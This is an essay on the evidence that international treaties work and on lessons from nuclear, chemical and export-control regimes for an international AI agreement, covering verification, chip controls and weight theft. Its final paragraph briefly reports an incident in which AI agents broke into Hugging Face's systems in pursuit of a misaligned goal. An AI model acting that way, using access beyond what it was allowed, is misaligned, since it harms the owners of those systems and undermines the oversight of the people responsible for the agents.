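In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their colleagues published the first systematic attempt to combine the statistical research on whether treaties work. Poirier told Nautilus that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies, of which only about 82 gave enough detail to combine. They analysed 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

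The studies measured different outcomes, from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty).

Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise findings that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for breaking it.

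Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only treaty design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Treaties seemed to do less when more countries negotiated them. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

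*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, published beforehand, set out the team's plan, including comparisons by field and by enforcement, so the main results are unlikely to come from a search for something striking. But finding no measurable effect does not show that treaties do not work. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 2 percent, with a standard error of 0.5, and another finds a cut of 10 percent, with a standard error of 10. The first result has a z-statistic of 4 and the second only 1, although the second treaty may have cut pollution by five times as much.

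The choice of treaties matters too. The synthesis left out agreements between only two countries, such as the US-Soviet missile treaties. It could include only treaties that someone had evaluated statistically. Weapons bans are hard to evaluate this way because success means that something did not happen. Treaties that every country has joined, such as the Montreal Protocol, are also hard to evaluate this way because there are no non-members to compare with members.

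Countries also choose which treaties to join. If mainly those that already intend to comply join, a treaty will look effective without changing what they do. The political scientist Jana von Stein raised this problem in 2005. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can attract countries that already intend to comply and still hold them to their promises. The opposite bias is also possible, since a harmless treaty will look harmful if the worst offenders sign it to improve their image.

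The finding about enforcement has the same weakness, because governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. The finding does fit Barrett and Dannenberg's card experiment, in which players contributed far more once they had linked contributions to trade. Some scholars object to judging treaties by compliance at all. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new AI bodies, says a rule can change how governments bargain even when they try to bend it.

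Besides deciding on penalties, governments need to work out how to get countries to join an agreement. Bernauer, Koubi and colleagues (2013) studied more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that promises of assistance attracted members and that monitoring and enforcement did not deter countries from joining. The Montreal Protocol combined assistance with penalties.

### Lessons from security agreements

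*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in five security arrangements: the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes, the START treaties on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of governments that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods.

They conclude that verification is essential, citing the Soviet programme that went undetected under the biological treaty. This is hard to reconcile with Poirier and Hoffman's result that oversight made no measurable difference. The discrepancy may arise partly because the synthesis pooled very different kinds of oversight, such as committees that read human rights reports and inspectors who measure plutonium. Comparing the biological and nuclear treaties is also difficult, because biological weapons are harder to inspect,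 which is partly why the biological treaty had no inspectors. Verification is probably necessary for restraint between rivals, but it achieves little if nobody acts on what inspectors find.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under START I, inspectors from each country kept a permanent watch at certain sites in the other and could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. The later New START treaty relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next February, citing Western support for Ukraine. A US-China agreement on AI could also fail because of a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, even if neither side had broken its terms.

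The Wassenaar Arrangement has the opposite weakness, because it makes every decision by consensus and has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia could therefore obstruct updates to the control lists, and other governments had to introduce controls outside the group. A single veto would do more damage in AI, where a list can go out of date within months. Wasil and colleagues point to the IAEA's board as a way of giving leading countries extra weight. The board guarantees 13 of its 35 seats to countries with advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest by election.

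### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

The idea of an IAEA for AI became popular in mid-2023, when OpenAI's leaders and UN Secretary-General António Guterres both raised it. Belfield proposes an agency that would monitor safety standards and help spread AI's benefits. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) also discusses the IAEA's combination of promotion and control. Gomes cites a 2025 proposal to open such an agency by 2028, starting with immediate talks between the United States and China. The 2028 date looks optimistic, because in late 2026 the two countries were still working out how to warn each other of accidents.

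Critics mainly doubt that such an agency could check anything important. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nothing equivalent exists for AI capabilities. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban was "practically impossible", because leading work may be secret, and because AI has many users and can be built into many systems. Other critics in *International AI Institutions* think governments would never agree to such close oversight, or fear that central control would entrench today's leading companies.

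Belfield answers three objections. The first is that software is intangible. He replies that training it takes expensive equipment and a great deal of power, which inspectors can monitor. The second is that governments disagree about the danger. He replies that the major governments already see a security risk and that tests of new models will provide more evidence. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he rejects because it has succeeded according to most assessments.

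His first answer is the most important, and it works better for declared sites than for hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the IAEA's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Counting chips in a known data centre checks that a declaration is correct. The IAEA failed to detect that Iraq's declarations were incomplete, and small AI sites would be easier to hide than Iraq's plants.

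Belfield also assumes that frontier training runs will keep growing. In 2024 he thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would be possible by 2030, which would need a data centre as conspicuous as a city. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models came from much smaller runs, which casts doubt on his assumption. Larger runs may still come, but an agency that watched only for them could miss dangerous models.

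*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss the IAEA stress its limits as a model, and many propose combining parts of several institutions instead. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification, is more hopeful. He concluded that the problems of verification for AI could become manageable if governments focused on chips and developed verification methods early.

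Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where it does not supply a design. It gives researchers a vocabulary. For example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power refrains from seeking dominance because rivals could sabotage its AI projects. The analogy also provides warnings. The Baruch Plan suggests that a country will reject controls that lock in a rival's lead. Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project led Toby Ord to doubt that secrecy could gain much time for safety research.

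These uses are real, but the review was likely to find them because Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. That criterion leaves out people who considered the analogy and dropped it.

Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* draws on a nuclear precedent that has had less attention. It suggests that countries without frontier AI developers could help verify an agreement, because they have no companies to favour and less use for stolen secrets. Its example is Australia, which hosts 21 stations in the network that detects nuclear tests. That network operates even though the 1996 test ban treaty has never taken effect, so governments can build a verification system before a treaty is in force. The article concedes that China would not see Australia, an American ally, as neutral.

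### How AI's features change the old mechanisms

Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments ran the first nuclear programmes. This weakens simple promises between governments, because each must first find out what its own companies are doing. It also strengthens the case for copying the chemical treaty, which allows inspections of private plants and protects their trade secrets. Companies may also lobby for rules, as chemical makers did. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that the heads of both companies made that call in September 2026. Trager and colleagues have proposed a body that would certify national regulators instead of inspecting companies, with trade barriers against countries that fail certification. Company secrets would stay within each country, but rival countries would have to trust each other's regulators.

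Material accounting can detect the theft of plutonium because some of it is missing, but it would not detect the theft of a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. A supplier also cannot take back a copied model the way the United States and Russia took back bomb-grade uranium. Preventing theft therefore matters more for AI models than for nuclear material. One critic quoted in *International AI Institutions* would imitate the IAEA's advisory missions on physical protection instead of its safeguards. But copying also makes benefits easier to share, because a developer can give the same model to every country that has the chips to run it, whereas a vaccine dose sent to one country is unavailable to others.

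Because AI is used across the economy, inspections are riskier for countries to accept, as Vaynman and Volpe's framework predicts, and a complete ban would be very costly. Wide use also makes trade penalties more powerful, because a country that stayed out of the agreement would lose more. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model of 100 countries, raising the value of open trade with each partner from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the tipping point for joining from 74 countries to 62. But the sellers would also lose more, so they might not carry out the threat.

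Institutions that grow slowly struggle most with fast technical change. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and got its stronger inspection powers only in 1997. If the number of calculations a model needs keeps falling sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²² in four years, which 16 H100 chips could do in under five months. The Montreal Protocol's power to tighten limits by vote is more valuable when technology changes this fast, but the United States and China would each want a veto. Fast change also makes cutting off supplies more effective, because a country's existing chips soon become outdated.

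The small number of chip makers strengthens export controls more than any other feature of AI. Belfield notes that each type of product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have far fewer. Smuggling would be harder to stop, though, because chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for border guards to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws a closer parallel with the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls on ingredients that, like chips, are ordinary commercial goods. And if a few American allies decide who gets chips, other countries may view the arrangement as another Baruch Plan.

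Unclear red lines weaken punishment. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and the IAEA can say how much missing uranium matters. Nobody knows which AI ability, or how much training, is too dangerous. Barrett's work on approaching catastrophes found that this kind of uncertainty can undo cooperation. Suppose 100 countries can each show restraint at a cost of 1, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 50. If they know that a single lapse will cause it, every country gains by holding back. If the danger point could equally well lie at any number of lapses from 1 to 100, one more lapse raises the risk by only 1 percentage point. The country responsible expects to lose

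0.01 × 50 = 0.5

which is less than the cost of restraint, so it goes ahead, and so do the others.

Better science could reduce the uncertainty, as it did for ozone. The UN's scientific panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). This gives governments a shared account of one failure, but it does not settle where they should set limits on AI.
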